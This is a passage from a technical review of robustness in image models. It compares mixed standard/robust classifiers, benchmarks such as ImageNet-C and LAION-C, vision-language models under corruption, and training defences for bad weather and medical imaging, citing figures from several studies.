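The experts also classified photographs of road traffic in real bad weather more accurately, with an average error of 14.5% compared with 16.2% for the ordinary pair. Most of the gain came in snow and sandstorms, with smaller gains in fog (17.7% against 19.0%) and rain (10.6% against 10.8%).

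### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy suggests another pair of specialists: a standard classifier $g$ and an adversarially trained one, $h$. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average their class probabilities with a weight of $a$ on the robust one:

$$p_i(x)=(1-a)\,g_i(x)+a\,h_i(x).$$

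An attacker can fool the standard classifier almost at will, so the mixture has to survive even when $g$ gives the whole probability to a wrong class. Let $m$ be the robust classifier's margin, meaning the probability of the correct class minus that of the runner-up. In this worst case, $g$ contributes $-(1-a)$ to the gap between the correct and wrong classes, and $h$ contributes at least $a\,m$. The correct class wins if

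$$a\,m-(1-a)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m>\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

If the robust classifier has weight $a = 0.6$, its margin must exceed about 0.67. For example, if it gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" 0.1, while the fooled classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1, the mixture gives "dog" 0.48 and "cat" 0.46, which is still correct. If the robust classifier is less sure and gives "dog" 0.75 and "cat" 0.15, the mixture wrongly predicts "cat", by 0.49 to 0.45. The margin only has to exceed about 0.11 when $a = 0.9$, but no margin is large enough when $a$ is 0.5 or less.

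If the robust classifier keeps a large enough margin for every change within the radius, the mixture provably keeps its answer too. One way to guarantee this is to limit how fast the classifier's probabilities can change. If no probability changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the margin shrinks by at most $2L$, and the mixture is safe up to a distance of

$$\frac{m-(1-a)/a}{2L}.$$

For a margin of 0.9, $a = 0.8$ and $L = 1$, this is 0.325, compared with 0.45 for the robust classifier alone. Few adversarially trained networks have a useful proven limit of this kind, so developers usually estimate the margin with strong attacks.

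The same threshold explains how the mixture gains clean accuracy. On an ordinary photograph, a confident standard classifier can change the mixture's prediction whenever the robust classifier's margin is below $(1-a)/a$. The mixture therefore works well if the robust classifier has a large margin when it is right, even under attack, and a small margin when it is wrong.

It is important here to average the classifiers' probabilities rather than the raw class scores they are computed from. Raw scores have no upper limit, so a fooled classifier with any weight, however small, could outweigh the robust one.

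### A mixing network

The standard classifier should get more weight on clean images and less on attacked ones, so a fixed weight is a compromise. Adaptive smoothing therefore uses a third network to choose $a$ for each image. This mixing network is a modified detector of adversarial examples.

Bai and colleagues prove that some choice of $a$ would make the mixture right whenever at least one of the two classifiers is right, provided that the permitted changes can't make images of different classes identical. But choosing $a$ as the proof does requires knowing which classifier is correct. Combining two classifiers could therefore avoid the trade-off in principle, but the proof doesn't show that a network can learn how to combine them.

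The best weight also depends on the attacker's target. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers attacked mixtures with different fixed weights and tested both classifiers on the resulting images. The robust classifier did better at nearly every weight, except when the attack was aimed almost entirely at it ($a$ above 0.9967). The standard classifier did better then because changes that fooled the robust one had little effect on it.

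An attacker can also target the mixing network by trying to lower $a$ and fool the standard classifier with the same change to the image. Bai and colleagues therefore gave their attacks full access to the mixing network and added a term to AutoAttack that pushes $a$ down. They also trained the mixing network on such attacks.

On CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing reached 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a max-norm radius of 8/255. At submission, it was the second most robust model on RobustBench, and its clean accuracy was ten points higher than any other listed model's. The mixture recovers accuracy on ordinary images, but its accuracy under attack is still less than half as high.

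### Changing confidence instead of learning a mixture

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) returns to a fixed weight and changes the two classifiers' confidence. Under attack, a standard classifier is often wrong with a confidence close to 1, which may be higher than its confidence when it correctly classifies a clean image. MixedNUTS removes this difference by assigning all the probability to the standard classifier's first choice on every image. This gives its correct answers on clean images more influence but adds little to its wrong answers under attack, which already had almost the maximum.

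The robust classifier then decides every disagreement. If its first choice is $y$ and the standard classifier's is $s$, the mixture picks $y$ only when

$$h_y(x)-h_s(x)>\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

MixedNUTS applies a nonlinear function to the robust classifier's raw scores before they become probabilities, to push the margins of correct predictions above the threshold and those of incorrect ones below it. Suppose $a = 0.6$ and the robust classifier has a margin of 0.5 on an attacked image it gets right and 0.3 on a clean image it gets wrong. Both margins are below the threshold of 0.67, so the standard classifier determines both predictions and misclassifies the attacked image. If the function raises 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers 0.3 to 0.2, the mixture gets both images right.

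In this simple case, moving the threshold to 0.4 would work equally well. But the function acts on the scores of all the classes, so unlike moving the threshold, it can also change which of two images has the larger margin. The function has only three adjustable values, which an efficient search can find without retraining either classifier. This makes the method practical on ImageNet and with large pre-trained models.

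On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS had 7.9 points higher clean accuracy than the best robust model that didn't use mixing, and 0.9 points lower robust accuracy. The researchers tested it with strengthened attacks, because ordinary attacks follow gradients and a classifier that always gives its first choice a probability of 1 has no useful gradient. With ordinary attacks, the system could have looked robust only because the search for adversarial examples had failed, as happened with several purifiers.

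### When the mixing network meets a shift

A learned mixing network is another component that can fail on unfamiliar images. According to earlier research that Bai and colleagues cite in the adaptive smoothing paper, detectors work on the types of attack in their training data but not necessarily on others. If the mixing network misclassifies a new attack as clean, it may give most of the weight to the standard classifier, which the attack can easily fool.

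Ordinary corruptions could cause the opposite error. A foggy photograph fits neither category for a mixing network that has learned to separate clean images from attacked ones. If the network treats fog as an attack, it relies on the adversarially trained classifier. That may be the worse choice, because adversarial training tends to lower accuracy in fog. The same mistake might do less harm with sensor noise, or even help, since adversarial training at a suitable radius improves accuracy on noisy images.

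Evidence on unfamiliar attacks is more encouraging. Bai and colleagues report that another group tested their mixed classifier on attacks that differed from those in training. The mixture was more robust than both its own robust classifier and the many other models in the comparison. This result doesn't show how the mixing network responds to fog, blur or a new camera.

Developers can limit the damage by setting a minimum for $a$. If the mixing network's output is always at least 0.6, the ensemble keeps any correct prediction that the robust classifier makes with a margin above 0.67. This loses some clean accuracy, because the standard classifier can no longer correct the robust classifier's high-confidence errors.

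A fixed mixture such as MixedNUTS has no detector to mislead, but it depends on the robust classifier's confidence. If a shift makes that classifier less confident in its correct answers, the standard classifier determines the prediction. If the shift makes it confident in wrong answers, the standard classifier can't correct them. Developers therefore need to check the margins of correct and incorrect predictions on images from where they will use the system, as well as on clean and attacked test images.

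## Do gains on corruption benchmarks carry over to other shifts?

Most of the gains described so far were measured on ImageNet-C or its CIFAR versions. They are useful to a developer only if they also appear on images unlike those in the benchmark. Checking this takes care, because a defence can raise accuracy under shift just by making the network better at the task in general.

### Effective robustness

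Taori and colleagues separate the two effects. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the clean accuracy of model $f$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on a shifted test set. They plot both for many standard networks and fit a curve, $\beta$, that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. Effective robustness is the part that the curve doesn't predict:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

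They pair this with relative robustness, $\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, where $f'$ is the network $f$ with the defence added. The invented cases below show why both measures are needed.

| | Clean (%) | Shifted (%) | Shifted, as predicted by $\beta$ (%) | $\rho$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 70 | 58 | 58 | 0 | – |
| With defence A | 76 | 65 | 65 | 0 | +7 |
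| With defence B | 70 | 62 | 58 | +4 | +4 |
| With defence C | 60 | 52 | 47 | +5 | −6 |

Defence A raises accuracy under shift by seven points, but any standard network with 76% clean accuracy would do as well, so a better architecture would have brought the same gain. Defence C has the highest effective robustness but is still a bad choice, because it lowers the network's accuracy under shift.

The curve describes a trend only among the networks used to fit it, all of which were trained on ImageNet. Different images are in-distribution for a model trained on billions of web images, so its distance from the curve partly reflects its training data.

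### The 2020 survey of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which included three kinds of natural shift. The models included 78 standard networks, 86 with a robustness method such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data.

- Four test sets came from a new round of image collection: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections.
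- Two tests used neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, and counted the network's worst answer within each group of frames.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

On the newly collected sets, clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy closely, with an $r^2$ of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Few robustness methods raised a network's shifted accuracy above this trend. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had much larger training sets, but their effective robustness, the margin above the trend, was only one or two points. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

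Robustness to synthetic changes predicted these results poorly. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on image corruptions correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. A link would be hard to detect on ImageNet-V2 because almost every model lies close to the trend, leaving little variation to explain. But the researchers reached similar conclusions with the other natural shifts.

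Adversarial training helped with neighbouring video frames by one measure, effective robustness, which averaged 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate on these sets than the standard version, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points respectively, as with defence C above.

The survey's clearest case of carry-over is ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions. On this set, DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate than its standard counterpart. The benefit is plausible because both methods disrupt texture, which also differs between photographs and paintings.

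Accuracy on ImageNet-A does not rise steadily with clean accuracy, because of how its creators chose the photographs. Networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate networks, each extra point of clean accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A small improvement in the network can therefore look like a large gain in robustness. Masked pre-training raised a ViT-B's accuracy by nine points on ImageNet-A and by 1.3 points on clean images, so the clean gain may explain much of the ImageNet-A gain.

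### What larger training sets changed

The survey predates models trained on web images and their captions, which have improved accuracy on renditions. The original CLIP is 14 points less accurate on ImageNet than the supervised ViT-B in the masked-autoencoder tests, but 27 points more accurate on ImageNet-R. No robustness method described so far produces a difference of that size without web data.

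It is less clear that such models generalise better. Li and colleagues point out that web collections already contain paintings and sketches, and cite research showing that the usual style benchmarks overlap with LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images. The gain is real either way for developers whose images resemble those on the web, but high scores on familiar styles are weak evidence that a model will handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

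*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images to measure how much larger training sets help. The tests covered random colour changes, two families of semi-transparent geometric masks, objects pasted onto artificial backgrounds, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The researchers call these changes attacks, but they did not search for the worst change to each image, so the results concern ordinary shifts, not adversarial robustness as defined here.

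They measure the attack success rate, the share of images the network classified correctly before the change that it gets wrong afterwards. The table gives the estimated effect of a tenfold increase, in percentage points.

| | Ten times the training images | Ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor considered alone | −3.2 | −13.4 |
| Both factors in one formula | −0.5 | −12.5 |

Large models usually have large training sets (the correlation in this sample is 0.59), so the apparent benefit of data in the first row includes some of the benefit of model size. When the formula includes both, the benefit of data is close to zero.

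That conclusion is probably too strong. The 36 networks also differ in architecture, training objective and the quality of their images, and a formula with only two sizes can't separate the effects of these differences. Two of the CLIP models allow a cleaner comparison. Both have the same architecture, 428 million parameters and images selected by the MetaCLIP method, but one trained on 400 million web images and the other on 2.5 billion. Their failure rates were 27.1% and 24.3%, a drop of about 3.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in data, which is close to the estimate for data alone. A single pair isn't conclusive, but Zimmerli and colleagues also report that more data almost always helped within a given CLIP architecture.

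The quality of the training images mattered as well as their number. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, after training without labels on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on 22 billion web images did almost as well.

Extra data reduced failures much more steeply on renditions than on ImageNet-C. Four large web-trained CLIP models failed on only 6% to 10% of renditions, compared with 31% to 35% for two versions of BEiTv2, a smaller model pre-trained by masked image modelling on at most 14 million images. At the highest ImageNet-C severity, the CLIP models were mostly no better than BEiTv2, failing on 30% to 52% of images compared with 31% to 36%.

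Zimmerli and colleagues suggest this happens because training sets usually lack noise, blur and weather effects. Li and colleagues start from the opposite view, that web images are full of them. Both could be partly right if many web images have mild blur and compression but few are as badly damaged as those at ImageNet-C's highest severity level.

### Does an augmentation help only with corruptions that resemble it?

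Augmentation has the same kind of familiarity problem. According to Li and colleagues, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie argued in 2021 that augmentations designed for robustness do well on ImageNet-C only because they resemble its corruptions. If so, a better ImageNet-C score is no reason to expect gains on corruptions that resemble neither the augmentation nor the benchmark.

Mintun and colleagues introduced ImageNet-C-bar to allow a wider test. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) describe it as ten new corruption styles picked from a larger set of real-world ones. On this benchmark, diffusion-based repair with DDA helped a ResNet-50 but slightly harmed two stronger networks.

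Whether a corruption is unfamiliar also depends on the defence, as AFA's success on wave-like corruptions showed. A fixed list of unusual corruptions can't remain unlike every future augmentation.

Zimmerli and colleagues tested resemblance more directly by changing one property of an alteration at a time. They fine-tuned ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s for three epochs, with a faint mask of polygons over half of the images. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, though it is ordinary augmentation with a fixed kind of mask and no adversarial search.

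The benefit of fine-tuning carried over to masks with new shapes. Masks made of five-sided and 20-sided polygons fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 38.7% and 46.8% of images, respectively, but fooled every fine-tuned version on less than 16%. Heavier masks, rotated masks and different numbers of polygons also caused few extra errors. But all the fine-tuned networks did worse when the masks had colours absent from training. Networks trained on two colour schemes did better than the network trained on one, and random variation in the masks helped further. Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy from 80% to between 75% and 77%.

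This supports a milder version of the resemblance argument. The networks generalised beyond the exact training masks, but only to masks that differed in properties training had made irrelevant, which did not include colour. The result also fits AugMix's success with randomly varied augmentations.

### LAION-C

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test web-trained models on distortions that are rare even online. They searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed pictures. A model trained on such pictures may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen the effects before. LAION-C uses six artificial distortions, each at five intensities.

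- **Mosaic** divides the image into a grid and replaces each tile with another picture of similar average colour. The grid grows from 4 by 4 to 28 by 28 tiles.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, slightly bent strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and similar figures.
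- **Stickers** scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it.
- **Luminance checkerboard** alternately brightens and darkens the cells of a 14 by 14 grid.

The researchers grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, and used 273 photographs from each broad class. Applying six distortions at five intensities produced just over 131,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models, and also gave 48,000 of the images to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept pictures and text.

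For comparison, 19 students classified distorted images in a darkened room. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Each student completed 600 trials and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The table gives accuracy averaged over the distortion intensities. Guessing would score about 6%.

| Accuracy (%) | Vertical lines | Mosaic | Glitched | Stickers | Checkerboard | Shapes | All six |
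|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 53.6 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.4 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 58.2 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 40.6 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 66.8 |
| CLIP ViT-H, fine-tuned | 51.2 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 24.6 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 57.3 |
| BEiTv2-L | 44.8 | 52.4 | 63.2 | 43.8 | 70.2 | 11.8 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.4 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 36.5 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
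| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.0 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 38.1 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 50.2 |
| Best person | 55.3 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 35.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 29.1 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people. The two score roughly the same on the first three distortions. Each student saw only two kinds of distortion, so about six students saw each kind, and a score based on one student's 300 images has a margin of error of five or six points. The models' lead on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers is far too large to be due to chance.

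The models could have that lead without seeing the objects better. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object and shapes about 93%, and Li and colleagues think that the models use the remaining bits of background. This raises accuracy when a dog is on a lawn, as dogs often are in ImageNet, but could lower it when the dog is somewhere unusual. A model could therefore score high on LAION-C and still depend on context in the way that ObjectNet and Waterbirds were designed to expose.

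The models also made different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two observers are each right 60% of the time, $p_e$ is $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. If they agree on 70% of the images, $\kappa$ is 0.375. Between people and models it ranged from about 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older networks.

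Good performance on one distortion does not always carry over to another in the same benchmark. BEiTv2 is one of the better models on stickers, at 43.8%, but it scores only 11.8% on geometric shapes, well below the ResNet-50, even though both distortions cover parts of the object. Li and colleagues suggest that masked pre-training might help with covered objects. The EVA models' strong results fit that idea, but BEiTv2's low score on shapes does not, since it also had masked pre-training.

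### Can models learn the distortions, and were they new?

Low scores would mean little if the distortions had destroyed all the useful information. To check whether any remained, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the CLIP ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions applied.

| Test images | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
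| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Most of the images are clearly solvable. The starting figures for shapes and stickers are uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by intensity averages to about 12% for shapes and 45% for stickers. At the highest intensity, accuracy after fine-tuning was only 47.7% on mosaics and 14.3% on stickers, so many of those images may be nearly unsolvable.

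The researchers offer three pieces of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. The search of LAION-400M shows that ImageNet-C's effects are common online, but it doesn't show that LAION-C's are absent. Two of these, photo mosaics and glitch effects, are established styles, and the code for the glitch effect was inspired by a public program for making such pictures.

The LAION-C paper also argues that its benchmark is harder than a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, on which the same models' accuracy levels off. But the researchers had adjusted LAION-C's top distortion intensities until either people or a ViT-B could only guess, and an image can be hard because most of the object is missing, even if the distortion is familiar.

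The third piece of evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and spreads of two image sets' features. With features from a CLIP model, the FID between LAION and LAION-C is about 70, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This shows that LAION-C's images are less typical of the web than ImageNet-C's, but not that they are missing from it. If one in 10,000 of LAION-400M's images were a photographic mosaic, a model could learn from 40,000 mosaics, but they would hardly change the average of the set's features.

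The fine-tuning results may be better evidence than any of these, because a network that already handled vertical lines well would not have gained 42 points from training on them. A matching test on ImageNet-C would make this evidence more convincing, but the researchers don't report one.

Progress on ImageNet-C still carried over to some extent. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on it, the two benchmarks' rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both. This doesn't show that a particular defence would carry over, because larger and more accurate models tend to do well on everything. It does suggest that ImageNet-C is still a reasonable way to make an initial choice among very different models, but a poor way to choose between similar ones.

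### Vision-language models on corrupted images

Vision-language models answer questions or write captions, which makes their robustness harder to measure. If the question gives away the answer, a model can keep its score without using the image. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) therefore applies corruptions both to tasks that depend on visual detail and to tasks that depend more on reasoning, to find out when models rely on what the text makes likely. It also adds changes in resolution and geometry to the usual noise, blur and weather.

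In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions and kept 849 varied ones on which corruption changed the answers of three small models. They then tested 13 models on these questions with 19 corruptions at five severities. Accuracy fell by 4.0 to 11.5 points. Because the researchers chose questions that were sensitive to corruption, these figures overstate the loss to expect in ordinary use.

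Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7%, and the largest drop, 11.5 points. Falcon2 had a clean accuracy of 44.1% and dropped 4.0 points. Weaker models have less accuracy to lose, so this pattern may not reflect a trade-off between ability and robustness. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%. Qwen2.5-VL would then have lost 28% of its accuracy above guessing, and Falcon2 21%. Emu3-Chat, the weakest model with 35.2% on clean images, would have lost 40%. On that rough adjustment, Qwen2.5-VL is in the middle of the group for robustness.

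The average loss also understates how many answers changed. Over all models and corruptions, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Sui and colleagues treat most of the corrections as instability, because stronger corruption produced more apparent improvement on questions a model had first got wrong and more damage on those it had got right. These corrections can even raise a model's accuracy under mild corruption. Sui and colleagues also warn that a model can become less confident in an answer that stays right, though its confidence in such answers fell by only about two percentage points on average.

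Blur did the most damage to previously correct answers. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, likewise report that motion blur and JPEG compression sharply reduced performance on captioning and question answering. JPEG compression is very common on the web, so having compressed images in a training set evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to strong compression. Larger models such as LLaVA were better at capturing meaning but did not always beat smaller ones.

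Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, also reached no clear answer on model size. Erol blurred 100 images to which a compressed seven-billion-parameter model and a 500-million-parameter model had both responded correctly. Each model then failed on three, so few that the test could have detected only a very large difference. Erol also cites two other studies. In MMRobustBench, which covers 14 corruptions on seven existing benchmarks, accuracy correlated only weakly with robustness. In a comparison of 84 CLIP models, the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

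## Which defences work together, and which suits a given system?

Developers often have to combine defences or choose between them, so they need studies that test several defences under one setup. Such studies are rare, partly because researchers tend to treat attacks and ordinary shifts as separate problems. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the 27 defences in its software toolkit by threat and lists only three against both attacks and ordinary shifts.

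### Random weather or worst-case weather

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared random augmentation with adversarial training when both alter the weather in a picture. They used a learned variation model $G(x,z)$, a network that takes a clear picture $x$ and a list of numbers $z$ and returns the same scene with snow or rain that depends on $z$. Training approximates

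$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{z\in Z_\rho}\ell\big(f_\theta(G(x,z)),y\big)\Big],$$

where $Z_\rho$ contains the weather up to a severity $\rho$. Random augmentation replaces the maximum with one random $z$. Worst-of-ten draws ten and keeps the one with the highest loss. Adversarial training changes $z$ over ten PGD steps to raise the loss.

The researchers trained a small convolutional network on 19,610 clear pictures of traffic signs, each 32 by 32 pixels, and repeated every experiment five times. The table gives accuracy and calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) at the highest test severity.

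| Training | Extra work per batch | Snow accuracy (%) | Rain accuracy (%) | Rain calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | none | under 70 | 57.9 | over 30 |
| Pixel attacks, max norm 8/255 | 10 attack steps | under 70 | 54.0 | over 30 |
| AugMix | random operations | about 55 | 29.7 | 54.6 |
| Random weather, severity 5 | 1 weather image | 76.1 | 59.2 | 20–22 |
| Worst of ten, severity 5 | 10 weather images | 76.2 | 59.5 | 20–22 |
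| Adversarial weather, severity 5 | 10 attack steps through $G$ | 75.8 | 62.8 | 20.6 |
| Random weather, severity 2 | 1 weather image | – | 66.1 | – |
| Adversarial weather, severity 2 | 10 attack steps through $G$ | – | 70.2 | – |

In snow, the search did not improve accuracy, and calibration error was around 20% with all three weather methods. In rain, the search raised accuracy by 4.1 points at training severity 2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 7.2). Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend random weather as the efficient choice and report no significant loss at the highest severity, but their own test shows a significant loss of accuracy in rain.

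The training severity mattered about as much as the search. In rain, random weather at severity 2 beat adversarial weather at severity 5 by 3.3 points, while in heavy snow some methods did two or three points better with severity 5. It therefore makes sense to tune the severity before running a search.

Adversarial weather took the longest to train, followed by worst-of-ten, random weather, ten-step pixel attacks and standard training. Random weather was slower than pixel attacks probably because the weather model is much larger than the four-layer classifier. The order could change with a large classifier.

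AugMix's poor result deserves little weight because it was tested without its consistency loss and compared with a weather model trained on examples of bad weather, which AugMix never uses. In an earlier study of brightness and contrast changes, which the paper cites, AugMix matched or beat the learned model on accuracy. The pixel attacks also used a radius meant for security, which is much larger than the one that works best against corruptions.

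### AugMix and attacks in one loss

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, changed AugMix's loss by replacing one of its two altered copies with an adversarial example $x+\delta$ and applying the label to that example:

$$\ell(p(x+\delta),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(x);\,p(A(x));\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

An older combination, RobustAugMix, applies the label to the clean image instead. With the probabilities from the earlier AugMix example (0.9 on the clean image, 0.6 on the AugMix copy and now 0.3 on the attacked image), JS is again 0.137 under both methods, but the label term is 0.105 for RobustAugMix and 1.204 for the new method, RTDA. RTDA therefore penalises the low probability on the attacked image far more.

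One study compared RTDA with standard training and five other defences on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, under PGD attacks and under changed contrast.

- On X-rays, RTDA was the only method that combined high robustness to attacks with good predictions on both clean and high-contrast images. Adversarial training alone was three to five points more accurate under strong attacks.
- On mammograms, RTDA beat every other method under attack up to a radius of 8. Only direct training on contrast changes did better on high-contrast images.
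- On ultrasound, RTDA kept more than 70% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with about 30% for RobustAugMix. But it lost some clean accuracy, adversarial training alone was at least as robust, and AugMix coped better with changed contrast.

The combination is usually a good compromise, though a specialised method often scores higher on the test it was designed for. The evidence on distribution shift is narrow, because RTDA's training images included the same kind of contrast change as the test images, and a new scanner could alter much more than contrast. The attacks were also limited to 20 steps of PGD, and stronger ones might lower the scores. If frames from one ultrasound video ended up in both the training and the test set, the ultrasound scores are too high.

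### Combinations that add little

Adaptive label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class as the augmentation gets stronger, since a heavily altered image may no longer show the object clearly. Siedel and colleagues tested a version that sets this target to $1-0.3\,\phi^2$, where $\phi$ runs from 0 for no alteration to 1 for the strongest. The target is 92.5% at half strength and 70% at full strength.

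On CIFAR-100, smoothing that adapted to random cropping raised clean accuracy from 76.6% to 78.0% but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 46.1% to 43.5%. With the more varied TrivialAugment, the formula above moved clean accuracy from 80.2% to 80.4% and corrupted accuracy from 62.6% to 62.4%, and both changes were smaller than the variation between runs. A version that lowered the labels much further cut corrupted accuracy on TinyImageNet from 31.0% to 26.4%. Siedel and colleagues conclude that varied augmentation already prevents the overfitting that smoothing is meant to prevent.

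Noise was a much better addition to TrivialAugment. Adding noisy patches to the training images raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 64.0% to 68.8% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. The patches probably helped because none of TrivialAugment's own operations adds noise.

### Bad weather in training, or repair first

In *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to prepare a detector, YOLOv5, for bad weather: training on real bad weather, training on synthetic weather, and repairing each picture before detection. They trained on driving scenes and tested on real photographs of traffic in fog, rain and snow from another dataset. They made the synthetic weather with physical formulas, an image generator or style transfer. Unlike the basic detector, the first five detectors below were also trained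 with colour changes, blur and blended images. All scores are mean average precision (mAP).

| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-weather training | 48.2 | 51.9 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| Real bad weather added | 48.4 | 52.3 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Weather from formulas added | 48.3 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 49.6 |
| Weather from a generator added | 48.1 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 48.8 |
| Weather from style transfer added | 48.0 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 |
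| Basic detector, no repair | 47.4 | 50.6 | 47.8 | 47.2 |
| Basic detector, best repair | – | 50.8 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| Basic detector, worst repair | – | 27.3 | 43.2 | 45.0 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that real bad-weather data is the best for training. In this table, it gives the highest scores in fog and snow but the lowest of the first five rows in rain. Style transfer has the highest average over the three conditions, at 51.0. Real bad-weather data averages 50.2, slightly below the 50.4 of clear-weather training. Each score comes from one training run, so differences of a point may be due to chance.

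The evidence against restoration is stronger. Only two of the 17 restoration methods raised mAP, by 0.2 points in fog and 0.5 in snow. This agrees with the small or negative effects of restoration on real haze and smoke. A literature review in *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025) also ranks restoring images before detection below training directly on bad-weather images. The *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) reports the same order for LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses.

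Training on synthetic weather doesn't always help. In *Vision in adverse weather* (2022), training racing-car detectors on synthetic night scenes raised their scores on real night scenes by 32 points on average, but training on synthetic water droplets slightly lowered the scores of two of the five detectors on real droplets.

Clean images can also help a detector learn from degraded ones. In *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation*, Pham (2026) trained a student detector on driving scenes with added noise and gave the clean versions to a teacher detector. An extra loss pulled the student's features towards the teacher's. Compared with training on noisy images alone, this raised the mAP of YOLO11s from 18.1 to 19.4 on new noisy scenes and from 11.7 to 13.6 on real fog, night, rain and snow. (This mAP averages over stricter overlap thresholds,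 so its values are lower than those above.) Another detector gained 1.6 points, but the confidence interval included zero.

The student runs alone after training, so the method adds nothing to prediction time. Despite its average gain, the student missed about 12% of the objects that the ordinary noisy-image detector had found. It was much more likely to keep or recover objects that the teacher detected. Pham also tried several training losses designed to exploit what the student had missed, but none reliably improved on the simple version.

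### Cooperative driving perception

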